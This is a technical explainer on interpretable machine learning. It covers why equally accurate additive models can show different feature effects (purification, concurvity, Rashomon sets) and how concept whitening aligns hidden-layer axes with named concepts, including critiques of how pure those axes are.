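The plots of an additive model show exactly how it computes its predictions, but an equally accurate additive model trained on the same data may have very different plots. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues compared three such models of the COMPAS data, with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. Race had no effect on the predicted risk of reoffending in one model and a strong effect in another. Predicted risk rose steeply with the length of a stay in jail in one model but did not change with it in another.

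Equally accurate additive models can show different effects because training compares only the sum of a model's terms with the data. If one term gains what another loses, the sum stays the same.

### Moving a constant between curves

The simplest trade moves a constant Δ from one curve to another:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + Δ] + [f₂(x₂) − Δ]

Once the curves are centred, Δ must be zero, because any other value would move their averages. These shifts never change a curve's shape, so they can mislead only a reader who cares whether a contribution is above or below zero.

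### Moving an effect into an interaction

Adding terms for pairs of features creates a more serious ambiguity. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give this example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The two sides are equal for every input, but the curve for x₁ rises on the left and falls on the right because the pair term on the right includes an extra 2x₁. Centring the curves doesn't help, since they can still slope in opposite directions.

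Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, resolve this by counting something as an interaction only if single-feature curves cannot express it. Their algorithm, purification, moves everything else out of the pair term. Suppose a flat's rent is 100 euros higher if it has both a balcony and a park view, and a model stores this entirely in a pair term:

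| | No park view | Park view |
|---|---|---|
| No balcony | 0 | 0 |
| Balcony | 0 | 100 |

The balcony seems to have no effect of its own. Purification first averages each row, which gives 0 and 50, and moves these averages into the balcony's curve. The rows that remain are (0, 0) and (−50, 50). The column averages are now −25 and 25, and these move into the curve for the park view. Finally, the algorithm centres the balcony's curve by moving its average of 25 into the intercept. The pair term is now

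| | No park view | Park view |
|---|---|---|
| No balcony | 25 | −25 |
| Balcony | −25 | 25 |

and each feature has a curve of its own, with the value −25 for "no" and 25 for "yes". A flat with both features still gets 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 100 euros, and any other flat gets nothing.

If the 100 euros required only one of the two features, the purified curves would be the same, but the intercept would be 75 and the signs in the pair term would flip. The purified pair terms for "both" and "either" are therefore equally strong, even though the two rules look like different kinds of interaction.

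In a purified model, every curve averages zero, and so does every row and column of a pair term. This is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. When the features are independent, we can see that it is unique by averaging the whole function over x₂. This eliminates f₂ and the pair term and leaves the intercept plus f₁(x₁), so the function determines f₁. When features are correlated, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm has to repeat the corrections. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount left to move shrinks by at least half at each step.

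The result depends on how common each combination of features is. The calculation above gave all four kinds of flat equal weight. If only 10% of flats have a park view, whether or not they have a balcony, the average for the balcony row falls from 50 to 10, so a balcony raises the rent by 10 euros on average instead of 50. Each number is correct for its own population of flats. Lengerich and colleagues think the true data distribution is the right one to use, but acknowledge that it is seldom known.

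Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of the output. If rent equals area times local price, the two variables interact in their effect on rent but not on its logarithm, because log(area × price) = log(area) + log(price).

Purification considerably changed the plots of real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with feature pairs on Californian house prices, and the raw pair term for latitude and longitude had its highest price in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, it no longer did. On COMPAS, many single-feature effects learned by boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in other models before purification, and agreed much better afterwards. The GA²M algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, so the pair terms should absorb less of the single-feature effects. Purification still noticeably changed its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of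 kidney function, in a model of intensive-care deaths.

Newer additive networks need this step too. *SCAN* (2026) describes a network that includes interactions among many features, and purifies its terms after training because the raw terms cannot be interpreted directly. Park and colleagues instead build the condition into the network by constructing each curve from small functions that average zero, and each pair term from products of these functions. The terms therefore stay pure throughout training.

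They tested this on three artificial functions by checking whether a model gave more importance to terms that were present than to absent ones. Their network's AUCs were between 0.94 and 1.00, while a NAM with feature pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.38, worse than guessing. On nine real datasets, they also measured how much the terms varied between training runs. Their network was the most stable in 17 of 18 comparisons with NAMs and Neural Basis Models. In the half of these comparisons without feature pairs, the condition only centres each term, so some of the advantage probably comes from the network's smoother curves.

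### When features carry the same information

Even a model with no pair terms and perfectly centred curves can be ambiguous if its features depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues define concurvity as a situation in which some function of one feature is approximately a sum of functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ hⱼ(xⱼ), where j runs over the other features

A multiple of hᵢ can then move into one curve while the others lose the same amount:

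fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) ≈ [fᵢ(xᵢ) + Δhᵢ(xᵢ)] + Σⱼ [fⱼ(xⱼ) − Δhⱼ(xⱼ)]

The two identical columns for area in the rent example were the simplest case. Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give a less obvious one. Let x₁ follow a bell curve centred on zero, let x₂ = |x₁|, and let the target be x₂. Every model of the form

Δ|x₁| + (1 − Δ)x₂

predicts the target perfectly. With Δ = 0, only x₂ matters, and with Δ = 1, only x₁ matters. With Δ = 3, the curve for x₂ slopes down even though the target is x₂ itself. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero, so an analyst who checked only the correlations between features would miss the problem.

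These models make the same predictions on the data but not on every input. For the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, which never occurs in the data, the model with Δ = 0 predicts 5 and the model with Δ = 3 predicts −7. Concurvity therefore differs from the constants and pair terms above, where one function has several descriptions. If the relationship between the features changes after training, models that looked equally good can give very different predictions.

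Additive models of time series can have the same problem. NeuralProphet, an additive forecasting model, builds daily and weekly patterns from waves. The seventh wave in the weekly pattern repeats seven times a week, so it is also a daily wave, and either pattern can contain it. By default, NeuralProphet avoids this overlap by using only three weekly waves. On an artificial series, the default setting gave an error of 0.385. Using many more waves in both patterns reduced the error to below 0.005, but the two patterns then contained many rapid waves that largely cancelled each other out.

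*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) separates two kinds of concurvity. Population concurvity is a real dependence between the features, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Empirical concurvity exists only in the sample. If 100 patients all have different ages and different weights, a flexible enough curve for age can match any curve for weight at all 100 points, so both curves fit the training data equally well. More data can resolve this, but more flexible curves need more data, so NAMs, whose curves are very flexible, are especially prone to empirical concurvity.

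### Two good answers in a simulation

Zhang and colleagues show the effect of concurvity in a simulation with seven features, adapted from earlier work by another researcher. They know the formula that generates the target:

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

The features depend on each other. X₅ is X₃² plus a little noise, so X₅³ is close to X₃⁶, and a curve for X₃ can replace the curve for X₅.

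They trained NAMs on different sets of features, five times each:

| Features in the model | Average test error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, so all three models are close to the best possible. The errors of the two smaller models differ by about 0.01, roughly as much as a model's error varies between runs. With real data, an analyst would have little reason to prefer the model that uses the features in the formula.

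X₃ does affect Y in this simulation, because it determines most of X₅, so the model with X₃ is not simply wrong. But its readers would not learn that the effect passes through X₅, and readers of the other model would see no sign that X₃ matters.

### Do different fitting algorithms agree?

When many models fit almost equally well, the fitting algorithm determines which one the user sees. Chang and colleagues compared several algorithms on ten classification datasets. The EBM cycles through all the features, which spreads credit among correlated ones. Their variant EBM-BF always uses the most useful feature next, which concentrates the credit. They also turned XGBoost into an additive model by limiting each tree to a single split. Splines tend to produce smooth curves, while FLAM, the fused lasso additive model, tends to produce flat stretches with few jumps.

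EBM-BF showed no effect of race in the COMPAS data, while the ordinary EBM showed a much larger one with nearly the same accuracy. A model can capture the effect of race through features correlated with it, so a flat curve for race doesn't show that the model treats groups alike. EBM-BF also did worse on some small groups. On census data, its loss was 5% higher than the EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other".

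To test which algorithm's curves were closest to the truth, Chang and colleagues made data with known curves. They trained a model on six real datasets, then kept the features and replaced the labels with ones generated by the model, so the model's curves were the true ones. They trained every algorithm on the new labels and measured the average gap between the learned curves and the true ones.

Each algorithm tended to do well on labels generated by its own kind of model. Chang and colleagues therefore used five label generators, scaled the results from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best, and kept each algorithm's lowest score.

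| Algorithm | Average AUC on ten real datasets | Average worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| XGBoost with single splits | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35.1 |
| EBM-BF | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20.3 |

The first four algorithms differ by at most 0.002 in AUC but by almost 19 points in fidelity, so accuracy is a poor guide to which curves to trust. But the fidelity scores are relative, so even the best algorithm may have been far from the truth.

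Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall. When they added up each algorithm's ranks on six criteria, the EBM came first with a total of 12.5 and XGBoost second with 13. One of the criteria rewards spreading credit over many features, which helps to reveal bias but doesn't test whether the curves are correct. FLAM and XGBoost did better than the EBM on the only criterion that compares curves with known ones.

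Tree-based models can also learn jumps that the true curve doesn't have. On real intensive-care data, their curves for systolic blood pressure dip near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when labels were generated from a smooth curve, the trees still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so part of the pattern may come from the algorithm.

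Di Cecco reports more agreement among additive models fitted in several ways, including NAMs, backfitting and boosted trees. The methods that converged learned matching curves. Agreement between methods is some evidence that a curve isn't produced by only one algorithm, but concurvity can still allow other curves to fit equally well.

### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues try to remove concurvity during training. They add a penalty for curves whose contributions rise and fall together across the data:

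R = 2 / (p(p − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

Here p is the number of features, and Corr is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. R, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average strength of correlation over all pairs of curves. Training minimises the prediction error plus λR.

On Californian house prices, the penalty reduced R from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the validation error from 0.59 to 0.66. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, but both showed only a small effect once it was added. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, hardly changed.

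Siems and colleagues prove that nonzero contributions cannot cancel out completely if they are all uncorrelated, but this doesn't make the model unique. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, a model can put the whole effect in either curve and leave the other flat, and both versions have zero penalty. In their experiments with identical features, NAMs used one or the other, with neither favoured. In 60 training runs on the house prices, the importance of latitude and longitude, and of bedrooms and households, fell into two clusters, as different runs relied more on different members of each pair. Each model became easier to read, but which model training produced still depended on the random starting weights.

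The penalty can also make the learned effects less accurate. If the target is x₁ + x₂ and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, their true contributions do too, so the correct model gets a heavy penalty. This may partly explain the lost accuracy on house prices, where latitude and longitude both matter.

Zhang and colleagues raise a further objection with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

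where the features again have a correlation of 0.9. As they strengthened the penalty, the NAM's curves became less correlated, but the contributions still depended on each other in a nonlinear way. A reader still couldn't separate the effect of x₁ from that of x₂. The test is demanding, because no additive model without pairs can represent the minimum of two features, but the objection applies more widely. In the earlier example with x₂ = |x₁|, the penalty brought the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, yet Siems and colleagues note that one contribution still looked like the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest a penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear dependence.

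### Looking at all the good models

Another approach is to study the many good models together, as a group called the Rashomon set. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to approximate this set for additive models with step-shaped curves. In most of the paper's experiments, a model belongs to the set if its loss is at most 1% above the lowest possible loss. The loss includes penalties for tall curves and for curves with many steps.

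If ω is the list of all the step heights and ω* is the best list, the loss L near the best model is approximately

L(ω) ≈ L(ω*) + ½(ω − ω*)ᵀH(ω − ω*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The models below a fixed loss therefore form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per step. Concurvity makes this ellipsoid long and thin because moving an effect between two curves barely changes the loss. Zhong and colleagues start with this ellipsoid and adjust it to cover as much of the true set as possible without including many worse models.

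Researchers can use the ellipsoid to calculate the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any good model. In diabetes data, glucose was the most important feature across the set of good models. This conclusion is much safer than one from a single model because it doesn't depend on which good model the algorithm happened to find.

They also checked a sudden dip near 330 in the MIMIC-II curve for blood oxygenation. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 jumped downward at that point, and some of the others jumped upward. The step contained only 0.012% of the data, so its height hardly affected the loss. This step is presumably separate from the one at 332, which has plenty of data because it includes the many patients whose values were filled in with the average.

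Refitting a model on random subsets of the data gives a less complete picture of the range of good models. When Zhong and colleagues did this with EBMs and logistic regression, the resulting models were often too similar to represent the whole range. Plots that overlay many NAMs trained on different splits, such as those of Agarwal and colleagues, may understate the range for the same reason.

Experts can also choose a model from the set. In the diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60. When a user asked for a curve that only falls, the software found a good model with one in 0.04 seconds. If a user draws a curve that no good model has, the software returns the closest one in the set. Choosing from the set makes sense when the data are trustworthy and the user's preference is about shape. It would be a poor way to correct the asthma effect in the pneumonia model, because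 the misleading data support the wrong sign and the software would move the user's correction back towards it.

### What do uncertainty bands cover?

Bouchiat and colleagues draw a band around every curve in LA-NAM, a Bayesian model that estimates a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single best value for each. LA-NAM approximates this distribution with a bell curve around the best weights, then calculates how much each shape function could vary. The bands widen where there are few patients, as does the spread between overlaid NAM curves.

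The bands deliberately leave out uncertainty from changes in one curve that another curve can offset. Bouchiat and colleagues explain why with two unknown numbers, b₁ and b₂, whose sum should be about 20. Many pairs fit, because b₁ can rise by any amount if b₂ falls by the same amount. With the settings in their example, a joint calculation gives each number a standard deviation of about 7.1, but holding b₂ fixed reduces the standard deviation of b₁ to about 1.0. LA-NAM calculates each curve's uncertainty with the others held fixed so that a curve's band doesn't widen just because a constant could move to another curve.

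That is reasonable for constants, which centring removes anyway. But it also leaves out the shifts of effect between features that concurvity allows, and these change the shapes of the curves. Bicarbonate and the anion gap, two blood measurements in MIMIC-III, are linearly dependent, and both can indicate that the blood is too acidic. LA-NAM used the anion gap and ignored bicarbonate. A reader who saw a narrow band around a flat bicarbonate curve would not learn from it that another model might use bicarbonate instead.

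A Rashomon set includes such trades because it lets all the curves change together. It therefore shows how different the whole model could be, whereas a LA-NAM band shows how precisely the data determine one curve if the other curves are right.

### Checking a model and learning about the world

These ambiguities matter little to someone who wants to know what a particular model computes. An engineer using the rent model with weights of 25 and −15 for the two identical area columns needs to know those weights, even though others would fit equally well. If someone enters different areas in the two columns, the prediction will be badly wrong. For models with pair terms, the engineer should purify the terms first and state which distribution they used, or the single-feature curves may show only part of each feature's effect.

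The same ambiguities are a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about patients or house prices. Zhang and colleagues think one identifiable model may be enough to automate decisions, because its behaviour is predictable, but that it isn't a safe basis for conclusions about the data. They recommend giving experts a range of good models, as Zhong and colleagues do, and letting them choose using their knowledge of the subject. Chang and colleagues point out that researchers in ecology, medicine and other fields have mostly used a single algorithm, typically splines, to look for patterns, and ask how many of the findings would have been different with another algorithm.

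Even an effect that appears in every good model may not be causal. A Rashomon set contains only models of the recorded features, and a missing feature can distort all of them in the same way. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data is an example, because the models had no feature for how intensively the hospital treated each patient. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) considers unrecorded causes and the existence of many good models together when measuring a feature's importance.

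## How does concept whitening tie an axis to a named concept?

An additive model can show how a patient's age affects a prediction because age is already a column in the data. A photograph has no column for "airplane", so concept whitening reserves one axis of a hidden layer for each named concept during training.

### Why an ordinary direction can mislead

In an image network, each axis of a hidden layer is usually the output of a filter, a pattern detector applied at every position in the image. Information about an object may be spread over many filters, so post-hoc methods such as TCAV look for a concept vector, a direction that combines their outputs. They train a linear classifier to separate pictures of the concept from random pictures and use the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest.

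This works well only if different concepts lie in clearly different directions, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do. Chen and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. One is that the activations may be far from the origin of the latent space. Suppose the average activation is (10, 11) for airplanes and (11, 10) for beds. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two averages it is 0.995, so they point in almost the same direction from the origin, even if the activations for airplanes and beds are well separated. Current models still have this problem. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.75 between two random activations of the same kind, text or image, in the middle layers of a model that generates both.

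Subtracting the overall average solves this, but the activations may also be stretched. If two axes each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, most points lie near a diagonal line. If airplanes then average (1, 2) and beds average (2, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.8, although they lie on opposite sides of the diagonal. Batch normalization, a standard layer in image networks, wouldn't help because it rescales each axis separately, and these axes already have the right mean and variance.

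### Whitening, then rotating

The concept whitening module takes the place of a batch normalization layer. It first centres and whitens the activations z:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variance of each axis and the covariance of each pair of axes. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it. Whitening divides the coordinates in these two directions by √1.8 and √0.2, which makes the spread equal in every direction. Measured along and across the diagonal, the average for airplanes becomes (1.58, −1.58) and the average for beds becomes (1.58, 1.58), so the two are now at right angles. I chose the numbers to make the angle exactly 90 degrees, which whitening doesn't guarantee in general.

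Neither average lies on an axis yet. Rotating everything by 45 degrees moves the airplane average to (2.24, 0) and the bed average to (0, 2.24), so the first axis can represent "airplane" and the second "bed".

The rotation doesn't undo the whitening. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, point out that infinitely many matrices W satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, and that they differ only by a rotation (or reflection). A matrix Q that rotates or reflects the space is orthogonal, which means that QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Replacing W with QᵀW therefore gives

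(QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

A whitened cloud of points has the same spread in every direction, so turning it changes neither the variances nor the correlations. Earlier uses of whitening in neural networks aimed to speed up training and had no use for this freedom. Chen and colleagues use it to choose the Q that solves

maximise Σⱼ qⱼ · mⱼ, subject to QᵀQ = I

where mⱼ is the average whitened activation of the example pictures for concept j, and qⱼ, the j-th column of Q, is the axis assigned to that concept. Each term is the concept's average score on its own axis. In a layer with 512 axes and three concepts, the other 509 axes have no names.

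Because the axes must stay at right angles, they can't all line up exactly with the averages of related concepts. If the averages for "airplane" and "sky" are equally long and 60 degrees apart, the best two axes each lie 15 degrees outside their concept's average. Sky pictures then score, on average, a little over a quarter as high on the "airplane" axis as airplane pictures do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for such pairs and suggest giving each general topic a group of axes that can correlate with one another.

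### The training loop

Training alternates between two tasks. In an ordinary step, the algorithm uses a batch of images from the main dataset to adjust the layers before and after the module to improve classification, while keeping Q fixed. The module calculates μ and W from each batch and keeps running averages of them for use after training. Calculating W exactly would require a slow decomposition of Σ, so the module uses a faster approximation from *Iterative Normalization* (2019).

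After every 20 batches, the algorithm takes a concept step. For each concept, it passes a small batch of example pictures through the network and averages their whitened activations. This step changes only Q. The example pictures can come from a different dataset, and they don't need labels for the main task.

An ordinary gradient step would stretch or skew Q, so that its columns were no longer at right angles. The algorithm instead uses the Cayley transform:

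Q_new = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient of the loss, with −mⱼ in the column for each concept and zeros in the columns for unnamed axes. A search procedure sets the step size η at each step. Swapping the rows and columns of A reverses its sign (Aᵀ = −A), so the matrix that multiplies Q is a rotation, and Q stays orthogonal after the update. The algorithm also averages G over successive concept steps because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of each mⱼ.

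Chen and colleagues note that problems of this type can be very hard to solve exactly. But if the averages mⱼ are fixed, this one is a form of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) gives an exact solution. Small steps still make sense during training because the averages change as the rest of the network learns.

An engineer can add concept whitening to a trained network by replacing one batch normalization layer with the concept whitening module and continuing training. The network usually converges within one epoch, a single pass through the data. Each concept step adds little computation, typically fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 matrix inversions.

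### From a feature map to one number

The explanation so far has assumed one activation per axis for each image. In a convolutional network, each filter instead produces a feature map, a grid of activations for different positions in the image. The module applies the same whitening and rotation at every position, so the "airplane" map shows where the network detects something airplane-like. But the concept step needs a single score per image.

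Chen and colleagues compared several ways to reduce an axis's activation map to a single score. Suppose an airplane produces a value of 8 in one cell of a 4-by-4 map and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.5 and the maximum is 8. They chose to divide the map into blocks, take the largest value in each block and average those values. With four 2-by-2 blocks, the score is 2.

The table shows the purity (AUC) of three concepts with each method, at an early and a late layer of ResNet18, an 18-layer network.

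| Score | Airplane, layer 2 | Bed, layer 2 | Person, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.820 | 0.687 | 0.714 | 0.981 | 0.853 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.589 | 0.759 | 0.992 | 0.904 | 0.969 |
| Average of block maxima | 0.818 | 0.692 | 0.757 | 0.993 | 0.906 | 0.966 |

Averaging works well for colours and textures that fill the picture, while taking the maximum works well for an object in one place. The chosen method does about as well as the better of the two in every column. The classifier doesn't use these scores, because the later layers receive the full maps.

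### Does the module reduce accuracy?

The main test used Places365, where the task is to classify pictures into 365 types of scene. The concepts came from MS COCO, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around 80 types of object. Chen and colleagues cropped the pictures to those boxes. They trained each network with three randomly chosen concepts, repeated this five times and averaged the results over different positions of the module.

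| Network | Original accuracy (%) | With concept whitening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

All the differences are below one percentage point, and the small gains may come from the extra epoch of training. In ResNet18, accuracy was lowest when the module was in layer 16, near the output, but still 53.5%. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. These results are good evidence that a few concept axes barely reduce accuracy on a large dataset, but nine named axes are a small fraction of the hundreds in a layer.

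### Are the concepts separate and pure?

To test whether the module separates concepts, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pictures of different concepts at layer 16 of ResNet18, using seven concepts. The average similarity was 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 with concept whitening. They also divided each value by the similarity within the two concepts, since pictures of the same object differ too. The average ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35.

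They also trained a standard network with an auxiliary loss that rewarded it for classifying the concepts on the first few axes. Its ratio was 0.85, and its average similarity between concepts was still about 0.74. A network can therefore learn to tell concepts apart without placing them at right angles. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement from concept whitening comes from centring and how much from removing correlations.

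The purity test used 14 of the 80 concepts, trained in two groups of seven, and measured how well each axis separated its concept from the other 79. The baselines were concept vectors from TCAV and a similar method, IBD, and the single best filter in a standard network. The whitened axes were generally purer across the eight layers tested. But the comparison probably favoured concept whitening somewhat, because the classifiers behind the concept vectors had learned to separate cropped objects from random Places365 scenes, whereas the test required them to separate one kind of cropped object from others.

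### What the axes respond to at different depths

A concept step changes only Q, so it finds the direction in which airplanes already score highest, given what the earlier layers compute. It doesn't teach those layers to detect airplanes. In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues describe a later variant that groups related axes. Their concept step also changes only Q, but they suggest that training the earlier layers on the concepts too might separate the concepts better.

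In layer 2 of ResNet18, the pictures that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects against a blue background. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours, and the "person" axis to dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. In layer 12, the "horse" axis responded to shapes like horse legs, and the "person" axis mainly to hands and faces. Chen and colleagues located these regions by covering one patch of an image at a time and checking where this reduced the score most. In layer 16, the top pictures showed the named objects.

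The early patterns also depend on how the concept step calculates its score. With a plain average over the feature map, the layer-2 "person" axis responded to dense texture instead of streaks of light. With the maximum, the "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours. These patterns are therefore not evidence that early layers represent a person in one fixed way.

Chen and colleagues ranked individual pictures against all the others on the "airplane" and "bed" axes to see how their scores depend on depth. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, but higher on "bed" in deeper ones. An orange sunset started high on "bed" and low on "airplane", but its "airplane" rank rose with depth even though it contained no airplane, perhaps because the network uses sky to detect airplanes. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, criticise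 the method for this kind of confusion, which they attribute to fitting each axis to the average of its example pictures. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each depth, with the module in a different layer, so the changing ranks don't show how a single network processes a picture.

### How much does a concept matter to the prediction?

The later layers may ignore even a pure axis, so Chen and colleagues also measured each concept's importance. They shuffled the values on one axis among the test images, left the other axes alone and divided the new loss by the original loss:

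importance of concept j = (loss after shuffling axis j) / (original loss)

If shuffling raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.30, the importance is 1.5. A value of 1 means shuffling made no difference. On Places365, "airplane" mattered much more than the other concepts for recognising an airfield, and its importance for recognising a bedroom was close to 1.

They then used the same measure on 9,058 images of skin lesions, where the task was to predict whether a lesion was malignant. Balanced accuracy was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without it. The two named concepts were a patient age under 20 and a lesion size of at least 10 millimetres. Age had an importance of about 1, and size was more important than roughly three quarters of the layer's 512 axes.

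The most important axis, number 76, had no named concept. The pictures that activated it most suggested that it responded to the borders of lesions, and doctors consider an irregular border an even stronger sign of melanoma than size. Chen and colleagues propose adding irregular borders as a named concept, but a doctor would first have to label the pictures, because the dataset doesn't record them.

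## How pure are concept-whitened axes, and do they show what the model uses?

Pictures of a concept can score highest on its concept-whitened axis even when that axis also carries information about other concepts, which later layers can use.

### Uncorrelated axes can share information

Whitening removes correlation, but not every kind of dependence. Suppose z₁ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and

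z₂ = (z₁² − 1)/√2

The average of z₁² is 1, so z₂ has mean 0. The variance of z₁² is 2, so dividing by √2 gives z₂ a variance of 1. The covariance of the two is

E[z₁z₂] = (E[z₁³] − E[z₁])/√2 = 0

because positive and negative values of z₁ cancel out. These axes already meet every condition of whitening, yet z₁ determines z₂ exactly. If z₁ is 2, z₂ must be about 2.12. A later layer that needed z₂ could compute it from the other axis.

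In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for shared information in a whitened network. They trained a small network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. The whitened layer had eight axes. They aligned one with "is a 1", another with "is a 2", and none with "is a 3". In most runs, only one of the two aligned axes reached an AUC above 0.8. They chose a run in which both exceeded 0.9, so that the axes would look pure by the usual test.

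They then trained a second network to recognise each concept from the activation map of a single axis. It could recognise a 1, a 2 or a 3 from any of the eight axes with over 95% accuracy. Every axis therefore carried a lot of information about all three digits, though less than the 95% suggests, because always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time if the six digits were equally common.

The AUC didn't detect this partly because it is computed from one number per axis, while the later layers receive the whole map. If a 2 produces a bright spot in the top left of a map and a 3 produces one in the bottom right, both digits can get the same score, but a later layer can easily distinguish them.

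Leakage also makes it harder to judge how much a concept matters. In Mahinpei and colleagues' network, the final layer weighted the "1" axis at 0.874 and the "2" axis at 0.056, although the two digits matter equally for the task. The network may have recognised 2s through other axes. The shuffling test that Chen and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it measures how much the network relies on everything an axis carries. Their skin-lesion model hardly used its axis for patients under 20, but it may have picked up signs of age elsewhere.

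Some leakage seems hard to avoid when concept values are graded rather than yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then bases its answer only on those predictions. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both true labels were therefore "no" for every image, so they couldn't help, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model reached 69% because its graded outputs reflected how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5.

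They suggest penalising the mutual information between axes, which also detects nonlinear dependence. This makes sense only if the concepts are independent. Even then, they point out, each axis could mix several concepts.

### Measuring the impurity

Real concepts often go together, so a perfectly good axis for one may help to predict another. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, allow for this by comparing each axis with the true label of its concept. They train small networks to predict every concept from every concept's axis and record the AUCs in a table. They make a second table by predicting every concept from the true labels. For k concepts, the oracle impurity score is

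OIS = (2/k) · ‖(table for the axes) − (table for the labels)‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

Suppose "airplane" and "bed" are independent. The table for the labels then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The table for the axes might be

| | Predicting "airplane" | Predicting "bed" |
|---|---|---|
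| "Airplane" axis | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| "Bed" axis | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The differences are 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which gives a score of 0.27.

A concept can also leak into a group of axes even if none of them predicts it well alone. The niche impurity score tests for this by removing the axes most correlated with a concept and measuring how well the remaining axes together predict it. It averages the resulting AUCs over all concepts and many removal cutoffs. A score near 0.5 means the remaining axes predict the concepts about as well as chance.

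Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied both scores to models trained on three datasets, one of synthetic tabular data and two of computer-drawn shapes, with three to six concepts per dataset. Concept bottleneck models had the purest representations. By the oracle score, whitened axes were at least as impure as the axes of models trained without concept labels. Scoring the full activation maps instead of one number per axis gave the whitened models even worse results.

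This is probably because the concept step only rotates the latent space, whereas a bottleneck model trains its earlier layers to predict the concepts. The oracle score also rises when an axis fails to predict its own concept, so some of the whitened models' measured impurity may come from poor alignment rather than leakage. These were small networks trained on simple data, and a large pretrained network might do better.

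Impurity matters when someone tries to correct a model by editing its concepts. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced a bottleneck model's concept values with the correct ones, its accuracy rose. The same kind of correction lowered accuracy in a less pure bottleneck model, probably because changing one concept's value also changed the information that later layers received about other concepts.

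### When concepts resemble each other

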